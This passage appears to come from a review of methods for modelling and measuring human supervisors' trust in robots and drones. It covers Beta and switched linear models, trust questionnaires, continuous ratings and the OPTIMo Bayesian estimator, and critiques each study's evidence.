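Supervisors form opinions of a machine while it is still working. Dagdanov and colleagues extended the Beta model so that trust can change at every step of a task. A person guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a tile around an obstacle. A program learned from these demonstrations to give each of the robot's movements a reward between −1 and 1. Rewards above a threshold increase α, the rest increase β, and a discount factor reduces the influence of older steps.

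The fitted weights were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure. The formula multiplies the success weight by the reward, so a good step adds at most 3.79 to α. It multiplies the failure weight by an exponential of the reward's size, so a bad step adds between 4.54 and about 12.3 to β. The model therefore emphasises failures more than the weights alone suggest, and part of this emphasis on failures comes from the formula rather than the data.

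The data came from one participant, a 25-year-old man with experience working with robots. In the last three of the five test tasks, the new model's end-of-task estimate was closer to his rating than the original Beta model's, by 10 to 18 percentage points. In the first two, it was slightly further away. The extension adds estimates of how trust changes during a task, but he gave ratings only at the end of each task, so we can't tell whether his trust changed as estimated.

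### Separate rules for good and bad spells

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) modelled unequal responses in a different way. Its 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots that searched a 50-by-50-kilometre region for 30 survivors. A slider set how far apart the robots were. A wider formation covered ground faster but detected survivors less reliably. Participants also did subtraction problems to earn points. Each participant had a one-minute practice and two full sessions. The researchers fitted the models to the first full session and tested them on the second.

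Communication was deliberately irregular because people and robots in the field don't exchange information at fixed intervals. The program sampled the survivor count or the slider only when its value had changed enough to matter. Participants started with a trust score based on a 14-item questionnaire and reported changes when they noticed them. Each report could raise trust by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it unchanged. If a participant reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they made a report.

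Away from the ends of the scale, the model has this form:

T(k+1) = A·T(k) + B·P(k) + G

T(k) is trust at moment k, and P(k) is the robots' performance, measured as their recent rate of finding survivors minus a longer-run rate. A sets how much old trust carries over, B sets how strongly performance moves trust, and G is a constant term. The model uses one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive. Williams and colleagues call it a switched linear model because it switches between two linear equations. Further rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

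The researchers fitted the values for each person, for everyone together, and for three clusters of people with similar carry-over:

| Cluster | Share of participants | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Similar carry-over in good and bad spells |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8.1% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the clusters seem to leave out two of the 51 participants. Even in the ambivalent cluster, B was 24.2 in bad spells and 8.88 in good ones, so a shortfall moved trust almost three times as far as an equal surplus. Failures weighed more than successes for most people in the study, but not for those in the optimistic cluster.

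In the pessimistic cluster, B was negative in both good and bad spells. Taken literally, this means that within either kind of spell, these people trusted the robots a little less when the robots did better. It seems more likely that the rate of finding survivors was a poor measure of what they were reacting to. That would be a problem for a performance-based model, because the cluster contains about a third of the participants.

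In the second session, the largest prediction errors were smaller for each cluster's model than for the single model of the whole population. For the pessimistic and optimistic clusters, they were also smaller than for the individual models. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models had been fitted to peculiarities of each person's first session that did not recur in the second. Pooling data from similar people gave each cluster's model more data and made it more stable.

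This explanation is plausible, but the comparison uses the worst case in each group. If each cluster's figure covers only its own members, the optimistic cluster's figure is the worst result among four people, while the individual models' figure is the worst among about fifty. A small group is less likely to include someone whose trust is predicted very badly. Comparing the average error for the same people under each kind of model would be a fairer test.

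### What the models take from ratings

Researchers fitted each of these models to people's trust ratings, then judged it by how well it predicted further ratings. The models can therefore show what changes the ratings, but not that the ratings measure trust. If participants pressed "no change" merely to restart the simulation, a model fitted to their answers would predict that their trust was steady even if it had changed.

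These models can reduce the number of questions, though. Williams and colleagues hope that a machine could assign a new supervisor to a cluster and then track that person's trust with very little self-reporting. The machine would probably still need some ratings to choose the cluster, and more to detect if the supervisor stopped behaving like its other members. Without any ratings, it would have to use average values, and Yang and colleagues' results show how far individuals can be from the average.

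Once a supervisor's personal parameters are fixed, the Beta model's prediction depends only on the machine's record of successes and failures. A model of takeovers could therefore use that record directly and leave trust out. Lee's equation for the use of the controllers doesn't show whether calculated trust would improve such a model, because its inputs were people's reported trust and self-confidence rather than trust calculated from the plant's performance.

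## Asking supervisors how much they trust the machine

Researchers fit the models in the previous section to people's ratings, so any error in the ratings carries over to the models. The usual argument for asking people is that trust is by definition an attitude, which only its holder can observe directly. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) conclude in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study which records only reliance does not measure trust. Being busy may lead people to rely on a machine they distrust, and Kohn and colleagues add that poor training may do the same.

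The machine's performance record can't replace asking supervisors how much they trust it either. Walker and colleagues (2023) point out that people's trust depends partly on subjective factors that do not always match how reliable a system is.

Researchers can also question supervisors before the first flight, when there is no behaviour to record. The answers can reveal why a supervisor trusts or distrusts the machine. A push on the stick looks the same whether the supervisor doubts the manufacturer's motives or the software's ability to recognise a reef.

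But the definition shows only that people might be able to report their trust, not that their reports are accurate or that a particular questionnaire measures trust.

### Which part of trust each measure captures

Kohn and colleagues sorted the available measures using the model of trust by Mayer and colleagues. Trust itself is only one of the model's six parts.

| Part of the model | Example for the drone's supervisor | Usual measure |
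|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | Believing that the drone is able to follow the shore | Questionnaires |
| Propensity to trust | Tending to trust machines in general | Questionnaires, usually before the first flight |
| Trust | Being willing to leave the drone in charge | Questionnaires, and possibly physiological signals |
| Perceived risk | Thinking that the reef could cost the aircraft | Outside the review's scope |
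| Risk-taking | Leaving the drone in charge over the reef | Behaviour, such as reliance and takeovers |
| Outcome | Getting the aircraft and its pictures home | Rarely used to measure trust |

On this view, a questionnaire and a log can give conflicting results without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Two questionnaires can conflict for the same reason. Many combine questions about the machine's qualities and questions about the person's own attitude into a single trust score. Kohn and colleagues caution against measuring trust only by asking how reliable or accurate a machine seems, because those questions come closer to measuring perceived trustworthiness.

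Propensity to trust has the most influence at the start and less as people gain experience with a particular machine. A rating taken after one minute of flight may therefore reflect the supervisor's general view of machines more than their trust in this drone.

The reviewers sorted the questionnaires mostly by their own judgement, because few come with a statement of which part they measure. They also relied on a theory of trust between colleagues. Kohn et al. acknowledge that perceived trustworthiness is the part that applies least well to machines, since people may not think a machine has integrity or benevolence.

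### What the questionnaires ask

One of the simplest instruments, by Muir and Moray (1996), has two questions. People rate their trust in the machine on a 100-point scale, then say how confident they are in that rating. Many later researchers dropped the second question. This saves time, but it makes a new supervisor's guess of 50 look the same as a 50 from someone who has watched the machine for weeks.

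Lee and Moray (1994) used a different pair of questions. They asked operators, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?", and how confident they were in doing the job by hand. The idea is that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Suppose two supervisors both rate their trust in a drone at 60, but one rates their confidence in their own flying at 80 and the other at 40. The first should tend to take over, and the second should tend to let the drone fly itself.

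A single question about trust is quick to answer, but researchers can't tell what people had in mind when they answered it. They also can't check whether a person's answers to related questions agree, which is a standard test of a questionnaire's reliability. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that one question can measure workload as accurately as a much longer survey, so a short measure isn't necessarily a bad one. They advise researchers who need a short measure to take a question from a tested questionnaire rather than write their own.

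The questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Some researchers report separate averages for the distrust and trust items. Others reverse the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, then average all twelve. If a supervisor averages 2 on the distrust items and 4 on the trust items, the reversed distrust average is 6 and the combined score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 4) ÷ 12 = 4.8. This looks like moderately high trust, even though the supervisor's average on the trust items was only at the middle of the scale.

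Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has sixteen items and separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral qualities. People can decline any item that does not seem to apply, which is useful for a coastline tracker because a supervisor who thinks it makes no sense to ask about a drone's integrity can skip the question. On the Jian questionnaire, the same supervisor must rate the statement that the system "has integrity", and a 4 could mean either that the system has moderate integrity or that theaptness of the question was unclear. If two supervisors skip different items on the Multi-Dimensional Measure, however, their averages are based on different questions.

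Körber's questionnaire has nineteen items in five groups: reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, and trust itself. One item reads, "The developers take my well-being seriously." For a drone, it probably makes more sense to ask about the developers' motives than the machine's. The questionnaire also separates understanding a machine from believing that its developers meant well, a distinction Xu's two-way split does not make.

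Schaefer's questionnaire for robots asks people what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways or have certain qualities, rather than asking directly about their attitude. The full version has forty items, so researchers normally use it only before and after a task. A shorter version has fourteen.

### Testing the most popular questionnaire

The Jian questionnaire is the most widely used of the published ones, but it scores only 46%, or six of thirteen criteria, in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, which rates questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. According to the database, Jian and colleagues did not define trust and reported no test of the questionnaire's reliability or validity. During development they tested single words, then turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Körber's questionnaire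 scores 62% in the database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry, even though Körber added two items after the analysis. These ratings cover how researchers developed a questionnaire and what they reported at the time, so a questionnaire with a poor rating can still do well in later tests.

Scharowski and colleagues ran one of the largest of these tests, with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two machines behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered easy questions correctly, while the bad one claimed, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people completed the Jian questionnaire with the word "AI" in place of "system".

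Answers to the questionnaire differed clearly between good and bad machines. The table gives the average answers, and its last column reverses the distrust average by subtracting it from 8.

| Video | Trust items | Distrust items | Distrust reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.69 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 3.19 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 5.10 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 3.05 |

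Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had correlations of about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker negative correlation. A statistical model in which one underlying attitude drives all twelve answers fitted their data badly, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores and never combining them.

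Even the two-factor model, the better of the two, fits imperfectly. On one common index of error, where a good model scores below 0.06, it scored 0.103 and the single-factor model scored 0.157. The two-factor model met the usual standard on two other indices, though.

The two factors may also not be two separate attitudes. Every distrust item is unfavourable to the machine and every trust item is favourable. If some people respond differently to unfavourable statements, their answers could produce two factors even if they had only one attitude. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two factors and could not rule out this explanation. Including unfavourably worded trust items, such as "I would hesitate to rely on the system", could help separate the effect of wording from that of distrust.

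The order and wording of the items could also raise or lower scores. In *Positive bias in the trust in automated systems survey*, Gutzwiller and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire itself could bias answers and found that it skews toward positive ratings. All five distrust items come first, so people consider whether a machine is deceptive or harmful before they consider whether it is reliable.

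The averages in the table suggest that a combined score could overstate trust. For all four videos, the reversed distrust items averaged about a point higher than the trust items. People who watch a chatbot get its sums wrong may have little trust in it without thinking it "underhanded". Averaging all twelve items counts this lack of suspicion as trust, and would raise the score by a little under half a point compared with the trust items alone. Reporting separate scores for trust and distrust avoids the problem, whether or not the two are distinct.

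McGrath and colleagues are more favourable to the questionnaire. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a phone-plan adviser. The system did its job well or badly in one study, and treated users fairly or unfairly in the other. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better system in every comparison, which is a very large difference. The scores therefore respond to integrity as well as performance.

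Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system. In the study of performance, adding them to a model that already included the system's performance, the person's general tendency to trust and some demographic details brought the variation explained to over 70%. Trust was then the only significant predictor. This supports a trust-based model, since measuring the person's state improved the prediction beyond what the system's performance allowed. But it is weak evidence about real takeovers, because people gave both sets of answers in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. Agreeing that "I can trust the system" is also close to agreeing that one would follow its recommendation.

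Because twelve items are too many for repeated use, McGrath and colleagues produced a three-item version covering people's confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, it gave similar results to the full questionnaire. It showed lower trust in an unfair assistant even though none of the three items mentions fairness. The short version can therefore show that trust has fallen but not why, so a researcher who wants to separate trust in the assistant's competence from trust in its intentions still needs a longer questionnaire.

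*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues that more than half of publications change the Jian questionnaire, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and researchers rarely test it again afterwards. Even that substitution may matter, because what a technology is called affects how people judge it.

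### Repeated reports and the area under the trust curve

A questionnaire at the end of a flight gives a single rating of trust, which may have changed many times along the way. To track those changes, researchers must ask for ratings during the task. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) repeatedly measured drivers' trust in a simulated automated car. All the drivers in their first experiment had to take over at the car's request, but only some experienced a malfunction. Repeated ratings let researchers compare the two groups before and after the malfunction.

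In Desai and colleagues' method, people report, at a signal or whenever they like, whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since their last report. A researcher can count these answers as +1, −1 and 0 and keep a running total. Plotted over the whole task, the totals form a trust curve, and the area under it reflects how high trust was and for how long. Kohn and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Yang and colleagues with proposing this area as a measure, and present Desai's reports as one way to collect enough data for it.

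In this made-up example, two supervisors report once a minute for eight minutes. We assume each total holds for one minute, so the area is the sum of the totals.

| Minute | First supervisor's report | Running total | Second supervisor's report | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
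| 6 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Area** | | **9** | | **−1** |

Both supervisors finish two steps above where they started, so if they began with equal trust, a questionnaire at the end might not distinguish them. The areas differ greatly because the second supervisor spent the first half of the flight below the starting level.

The area has no natural zero, so a supervisor who begins very confident and one who begins deeply suspicious will get the same area if they report the same changes. A questionnaire before the flight, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, solves this problem. The equal steps are harder to justify. In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment, wrong advice moved trust about three times as far as right advice did. If the same is true of the drone's supervisor, counting one step down for a failure and one step up for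 a success would make trust look much higher than it is. A large area isn't necessarily good, because the supervisor may have trusted a bad machine throughout. To assess calibration, the researcher has to compare the curve with the machine's reliability.

Mistaken presses do more damage here than in most measures because each report builds on the last. Suppose the first supervisor had meant to report a gain at minute 2 but pressed the button for a loss. Every total from then on would be two steps too low, and the area would fall from 9 to −5. On a scale with fixed positions, a mistake lasts only until the next rating. Researchers who use up-and-down reports could limit the damage by adding an undo button or by occasionally asking for a full rating to reset the total.

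### Ratings at any time

A slider that people can move whenever they like records a level of trust rather than a change, and lets them decide when their trust has changed enough to report. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, tested one with 65 students, who directed a robot arm on a simulated space station. In each of ten trials, the arm picked up four coloured cubes and put them on a rack. The screen showed which of two programs controlled the arm. Gamma always placed the cubes correctly, and Echo misplaced half of them. The trust slider, below the video, ran from 0 to 100, and the students could use or ignore it.

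Students moved the slider during 556 of the 2,061 cube placements, or about 27%. When they moved it, they raised it by an average of 16 points under Gamma and lowered it by an average of 15 under Echo. The slider kept its position when the program changed, so part of each average may come from students moving it back to the level they had already settled on for that program.

When asked afterwards why their trust had changed, 85% mentioned accuracy or where the arm put the cubes, and 15% mentioned its behaviour. Nobody had told them what trust meant or what to base it on. But they had little besides performance to judge, because the arm had no goals of its own to suspect and its two programs differed only in accuracy. The answers show that people can rate performance-centric trust without being told to, but not that performance would matter most if they also doubted the machine's intentions.

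Students mostly waited to see whether the arm had succeeded before rating it. In the fitted model, a student was about seven times as likely to make a rating at any given moment after the arm had placed a cube as before, and about ten times as likely for the last cube in a trial. Success or failure made little difference to when students rated the arm.

The students gave most of their ratings after the last cube, when they had unlimited time to respond. The arm began the next pick-up about ten seconds after placing each earlier cube. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people wanted to see more of the robot's work before judging it, but they also note the time pressure, and both may have played a part. If time pressure suppresses ratings, they will tend to be missing from the busiest moments. A drone supervisor fighting a crosswind over a reef is unlikely to stop and move a slider, though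 their trust may be changing faster than at any other point in the flight. A model that learns only from voluntary ratings would then learn mostly from calm periods.

An unmoved slider is also ambiguous. The supervisor's trust may be unchanged, or they may be busy or have forgotten about the slider. Resetting it to the middle after each task would probably produce more ratings, but Dekarske and colleagues avoided this because it might prompt people to answer when their trust had not changed. Researchers must either miss some changes or distract supervisors from the task to catch them. One student moved the slider to find out whether it affected the robot. This is harmless in an experiment where the slider has no effect, but if a robot did adjust its behaviour to the ratings, supervisors could learn to use the slider as a control, and its position would no longer reflect only their trust.

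### Physiological signals

Signals from the body could in principle fill the gaps without interrupting anyone. Skin conductance rises with sweating, gaze shows how often a supervisor checks the machine, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up the brain's response to an unexpected error. None of these signals is specific to trust. Sweating also increases with excitement and workload, and a supervisor may look at the drone's camera picture out of interest in the scenery. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to behavioural measures and regard brain measures of trust in automation as still experimental. They advise against relying mainly on skin conductance or heart rate, which they doubt will ever be more than a "moderate correlate of trust". To estimate trust from any of these signals, researchers need examples in which they already know how much the person trusted the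 machine, and those normally come from ratings or behaviour. A program that learns from ratings and classifies 80% of new cases correctly has matched the ratings 80% of the time, so if people overstated their trust in those ratings, the program would learn to overstate it too.

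## Estimating trust from performance, interventions and reports together

Ratings, intervention logs and the machine's performance record each leave gaps that the others can partly fill. The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek, combines all three. It treats trust as a hidden quantity between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (complete trust). In the model, the drone's performance raises or lowers trust, and the supervisor's interventions and reports are evidence of its current level.

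OPTIMo falls between the two families. It calculates changes in trust from the machine's results, as Lee and Moray's equation does. It also uses takeovers to estimate trust, as the behavioural measures do, but treats them as imperfect evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

### What the model observes

OPTIMo divides a flight into short windows, which last three seconds in its real-time version. For each window k, it uses these quantities:

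| Symbol | Meaning | Role |
|---|---|---|
| t(k) | The supervisor's trust | Hidden |
| p(k) | Share of camera frames for which the software produced a steering command | Moves trust |
| i(k) | 1 if the supervisor steered at any point, otherwise 0 | Evidence of trust |
| e(k) | 1 if the task target changed, otherwise 0 | Another possible cause of an intervention |
| c(k) | A report that trust has risen (+1), fallen (−1) or stayed the same (0), if there is one | Evidence of a change in trust |
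| f(k) | A rating of trust from 0 to 1, if there is one | Evidence of trust |

The thesis defines p(k) as the share of frames for which the software failed to produce a command, but its calculations treat p(k) = 1 as good performance. The table follows the calculations, because under the written definition the fitted model would raise trust whenever the software failed.

In this model, performance includes only failures the software can detect in itself. The Barbados drone mistook a reef for land and headed out to sea. Its software was probably still producing a command for every frame, so p(k) would have stayed at 1, and only the operator's reaction could have lowered the model's estimate of trust.

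A *dynamic Bayesian network* links these quantities using probability rules that connect causes to effects within each time window, and each window to the next.

### How performance moves trust

The first rule gives the level of trust that the model expects in the current window:

μ(k) = t(k−1) + w₁ + w₂p(k) + w₃[p(k) − p(k−1)]

Trust starts from its previous level, t(k−1). The weight w₁ is a constant drift, w₂ is the effect of current performance, and w₃ is the effect of a change in performance. People's trust also changes for reasons the equation leaves out, so actual trust can differ a little from μ(k). The model represents this difference with a bell curve centered on μ(k), which has a standard deviation of 0.005 and is cut off at 0 and 1.

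For one participant, Xu's fitted weights were −0.0089 for w₁, 0.0153 for w₂ and 0.0029 for w₃. These weights give the following changes per three-second window. The last row applies them to a case the thesis does not work through.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| The software keeps working | −0.0089 + 0.0153 | +0.0064 |
| The software fails for the first time | −0.0089 − 0.0029 | −0.0118 |
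| The software is still failing | −0.0089 | −0.0089 |
| The software recovers | −0.0089 + 0.0153 + 0.0029 | +0.0093 |

A failure that lasted 15 seconds would lower this person's trust by about 0.047, and the software would then have to work for 21 seconds to win it back. Failures count for more than successes here too, although by less than in Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment. (One table in the thesis gives the window as 300 seconds. The text and the worked example both use three, and with 300 seconds a gain of 0.0064 would take five minutes.)

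Unlike in the Beta model, these changes do not shrink with experience. Just under eight minutes of faultless flying would take this participant from complete distrust to complete trust. Dagdanov and colleagues object to dynamic Bayesian networks for this reason. But a different update rule could presumably make trust stabilise, so the objection applies more to OPTIMo's equation than to these networks in general.

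### What an intervention reveals

The second rule gives the probability that the supervisor intervenes during a window:

P(intervention) = S(v₀ + v₁t(k) + v₂[t(k) − t(k−1)] + v₃e(k))

The S-shaped curve S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The constant v₀ allows for people who like to micromanage. The other three weights apply to the current level of trust, its latest change, and an outside cause.

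For the same participant, v₀ was 131.2 and v₁ was −157.1. If trust is steady at 0.8 and the target has not changed, the sum in brackets is 131.2 − 157.1 × 0.8 = 5.52, which gives a 0.996 probability of an intervention. At a steady trust of 0.87, the sum is −5.48 and the probability drops to 0.004. An intervention is as likely as not when trust is steady at about 0.835.

This participant would therefore be almost certain to take over whether their trust was 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. An intervention shows that trust has fallen below the threshold, but almost nothing about how far. To estimate that, the model has to use the ratings and its running calculation from performance.

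The threshold also shifts with the change in trust, because v₂ was −9,887. If trust is rising by 0.0064 per window, the threshold falls to about 0.43. If trust is falling by 0.0089, the model predicts an intervention even when trust is nearly complete. This participant's takeovers had more to do with falls in trust than with low trust. Since the expected falls come directly from software failures, the fitted model comes close to a much simpler rule that the supervisor takes over when the software fails. These weights are from one person, and other participants' could differ.

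The weight for outside causes, v₃, was 83.84, which is large enough to make an intervention almost certain when the target changes, even if trust is steady and complete. Because this is true at any level of steady trust, an intervention at that moment barely changes the trust estimate. This improves on counting takeovers, which would record a change of destination as distrust. But the study recorded only target changes as outside causes, and the computer knew when they occurred. Xu mentions wind as another possible cause. Unless wind were added to the model, a supervisor who weaved the drone through a headwind by hand would appear to be losing trust in it.

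### Combining the evidence

A third rule covers reports of gained or lost trust. A person is likely to report a gain once their trust has risen by more than a small amount, which varies from person to person, and to report a loss after a similar fall. The remaining probability goes to a report of "unchanged". The rule also allows for wrong presses, because participants in the study admitted to making them.

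With the published weights, the probability of "unchanged" never exceeds about 19%, even when trust has not moved. In that case, gains and losses each have a probability of about 41%. The model therefore never predicts "unchanged" as this participant's most likely answer, although the instructions told everyone to press that button by default.

The model treats ratings more simply, assuming that they fall around the true level of trust with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A rating of 0.7 is therefore good evidence that trust is near 0.7, but only weak evidence against 0.6.

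The model never settles on a single value for trust. It divides the scale into 300 narrow bands and gives each a probability. With a new supervisor, all the bands start out equal, because participants found it hard to say how much they trusted a robot they had never used. After each window, the computer updates the probabilities in three steps, a procedure called *filtering*:

1. It shifts and spreads the probabilities according to the first rule, using the software's latest performance.
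2. It multiplies each band's probability by the chance that a supervisor with that level of trust would have done what this supervisor did.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Here is a made-up example with four bands instead of 300. It uses the participant's weights, with trust assumed to be steady and the target unchanged.

| Trust | Probability before | After an intervention | After no intervention |
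|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25% | 43.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.84 | 25% | 13.7% | 40.5% |
| 0.88 | 25% | Under 0.1% | 59.3% |

The intervention nearly rules out 0.88 but does not help distinguish 0.60 from 0.80. A rating of 0.6 at the end of the session would help distinguish them.

Keeping the whole probability distribution also helps when the evidence conflicts. If the software keeps failing while an inattentive supervisor keeps reporting gains in trust, the distribution can form two separate peaks, one at high trust and one at low. A single number from a regression would not show this conflict. Xu recommends tracking the distribution's average from window to window, because the most probable value can jump from one peak to the other.

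### Fitting the model to one person

The weights differ between supervisors, so the model needs some recorded sessions with each one. The fitting procedure starts with random weights and estimates the supervisor's trust at each moment in those sessions. Because the sessions are over, it can use evidence from after each moment as well as before it. It then adjusts the weights to fit these estimates and the recorded behaviour, and repeats both steps until the weights barely change. Xu ran the procedure several times from different starting weights, because a single run can get stuck on a poor solution.

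This procedure is partly circular, since each round estimates trust from the weights and the weights from trust. The ratings constrain the estimates. Without them, the hidden quantity could be whatever best explained the interventions, and there would be little reason to call it trust.

Xu set a few values by hand for all participants. One was the 0.005 standard deviation in the first rule, because fitting it automatically produced overconfident estimates. Xu chose 0.005 by comparing how well different values predicted the same participants' answers, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

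### Testing the model

Xu recruited 21 robotics researchers, mostly graduate students, at a Canadian field trial in 2014. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, a forest path, a coastline and the edges of a fjord in satellite images. They could steer it with a gamepad, which vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt them to report whether their trust had changed. They also rated their trust after each short session. A score on the screen grew at a tenth of the normal rate while they were steering, which gave them a reason unrelated to trust to leave the controls alone.

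Each person completed ten recorded sessions. Xu fitted the model to the first five and used it to predict the other five, which repeated the same routes. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts the same person under conditions it was fitted to, but not how well it would do over new terrain or with a different machine.

For the participant whose weights appear above, the model predicted ratings with a root-mean-square error of 0.09. It predicted interventions correctly in 72% of cases and reports of changed trust in 70%. The 72% is hard to judge without knowing how often this participant took over. If the participant did so in 28% of the windows, a model that always predicted "no intervention" would also have been right 72% of the time.

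Xu compared OPTIMo's predictions of ratings across all participants with predictions from two older kinds of model, Lee and Moray's model and a regression from earlier in the thesis. The regression predicts changes in trust from software failures, interventions and, in some versions, how far the drone strayed from its route.

| Model | Fitted to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 150-second windows | Each person | 0.12 |
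| OPTIMo, 3-second windows | Each person | 0.16 |
| Lee and Moray's, with an outside measure of performance | Everyone together | 0.14 |
| Lee and Moray's, with an outside measure of performance | Each person | 0.27 |
| Lee and Moray's, with software failures only | Each person | 0.32 |
| Xu's regression | Everyone together | 0.19 |
| Xu's regression, with the distance from the route | Each person | 0.36 |
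| Xu's regression, without that distance | Each person | 0.76 |

OPTIMo was far more accurate than the other models that Xu fitted to each person. Those models learned from only a few ratings per person, while OPTIMo could also learn from the interventions in every window and from the frequent reports. The best argument for combining these sources is that a model can then estimate trust more accurately without needing more ratings.

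The comparison makes a weaker case for fitting the model to each person. Both older models did much better with one set of weights for everybody, and the pooled version of Lee and Moray's model beat OPTIMo's three-second version. That pooled model had the advantage of a measure that a real drone would not normally have, which recorded whether the boundary had left the camera's view completely. Xu reports no pooled version of OPTIMo, so OPTIMo's success could owe more to the extra evidence than to the personal weights.

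OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of seven of the 21 participants, compared with two or three for the older models fitted to each person. A running total of the up-and-down reports, the basis of the Area Under the Trust Curve, correlated significantly with the ratings of eight. These counts are weak evidence of which method is best, because with five test ratings per person, only the strongest correlations can reach significance.

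Xu compared the models only on ratings, so the test also doesn't show that a hidden trust state is necessary for predicting interventions. Showing that would require a comparison with a model that predicts interventions from software failures and target changes alone.

### What later estimators changed

Some recent models keep the hidden state but change how it behaves or how researchers check it. The 2025 model by Williams and colleagues includes an equation that calculates the supervisor's interventions from trust, as OPTIMo does, but their results cover only trust. Letting trust depend on its last two values made little difference for any participant, which supports OPTIMo's simpler assumption that only the latest value carries over.

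*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses an input-output hidden Markov model to estimate the probability that a person's trust is high. In this model, outside events influence a hidden state, which influences what people do. Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, and the researchers averaged both measures over groups of three trials. The median estimated probability rose with the ratings, and the paper concludes that the hidden state can be interpreted as trust. This comparison is a useful test of that interpretation, but a rising median is compatible with large errors for individual people, and averaging smooths out the quick changes that a robot would need to detect.

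In *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad had 45 people play four sessions of a bluffing card game with advice from a small humanoid robot. Their model takes its starting value from two questionnaires, one about trusting people in general and one about the robot. After each piece of advice, it moves the trust estimate a quarter of the way toward a score for the latest experience. That score depends on the robot's performance, whether the player overrode the advice, how risky the player's position was, and the degree of mismatch between overrides and the robot's mistakes.

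The paper reports that participants' ratings and the session number together explain 75.0% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 15.4% for an earlier version. But when the researchers predicted ratings from the model's scores, the scores explained only 6.3% of the variation. This conflicts with the paper's correlation of 0.847 between scores and ratings, which implies that each explains about 72% of the variation in the other. The 6.3% figure fits the published averages and spreads better, because the slope in the first analysis would require the scores to vary more than they did. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that adding risk and uncertainty improves an estimate of trust.

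Other researchers estimate trust from how people move. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm helps a person mix chemicals. Sensors record where the person's head points, how far they move from their starting position, how quickly they respond, and how closely their hand speed matches the robot's. The system also measures how smooth and how curved the robot's path is. This kind of work has no overrides to log, so OPTIMo's main evidence would be missing.

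Campagna and colleagues had participants compare pairs of robot movements and choose the one that better promoted trust. They then trained a program to predict the choice from the differences in the signals, and the best version was right 84.07% of the time. With this method, they did not have to assume in advance what each signal meant. Earlier studies disagree, for example, about whether people who distrust a robot back away or freeze.

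Choosing between two movements is probably easier than putting a number on trust, but the answer shows only which movement someone trusts more, and they might distrust both. The program's inputs also include features of the movements themselves, so it could have scored well partly by learning that people prefer smooth paths, while making little use of the person's behaviour.

### Setting intentions aside

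Xu asked participants, in a tutorial before they flew the drone, to set aside any doubts about its intentions, and OPTIMo has no term for such doubts. Its accuracy figures therefore apply only to performance-centric trust.

The supervisor who suspects the manufacturer of collecting reef images for another customer might take over near every reef even though the drone is flying well. OPTIMo could attribute these takeovers only to low or falling trust in the drone's performance, a change of target, or a general readiness to intervene. It would probably lower its trust estimate, even though the supervisor's opinion of the drone's flying had not changed. If the drone responded by flying more carefully, that would not address the supervisor's suspicion of the manufacturer.

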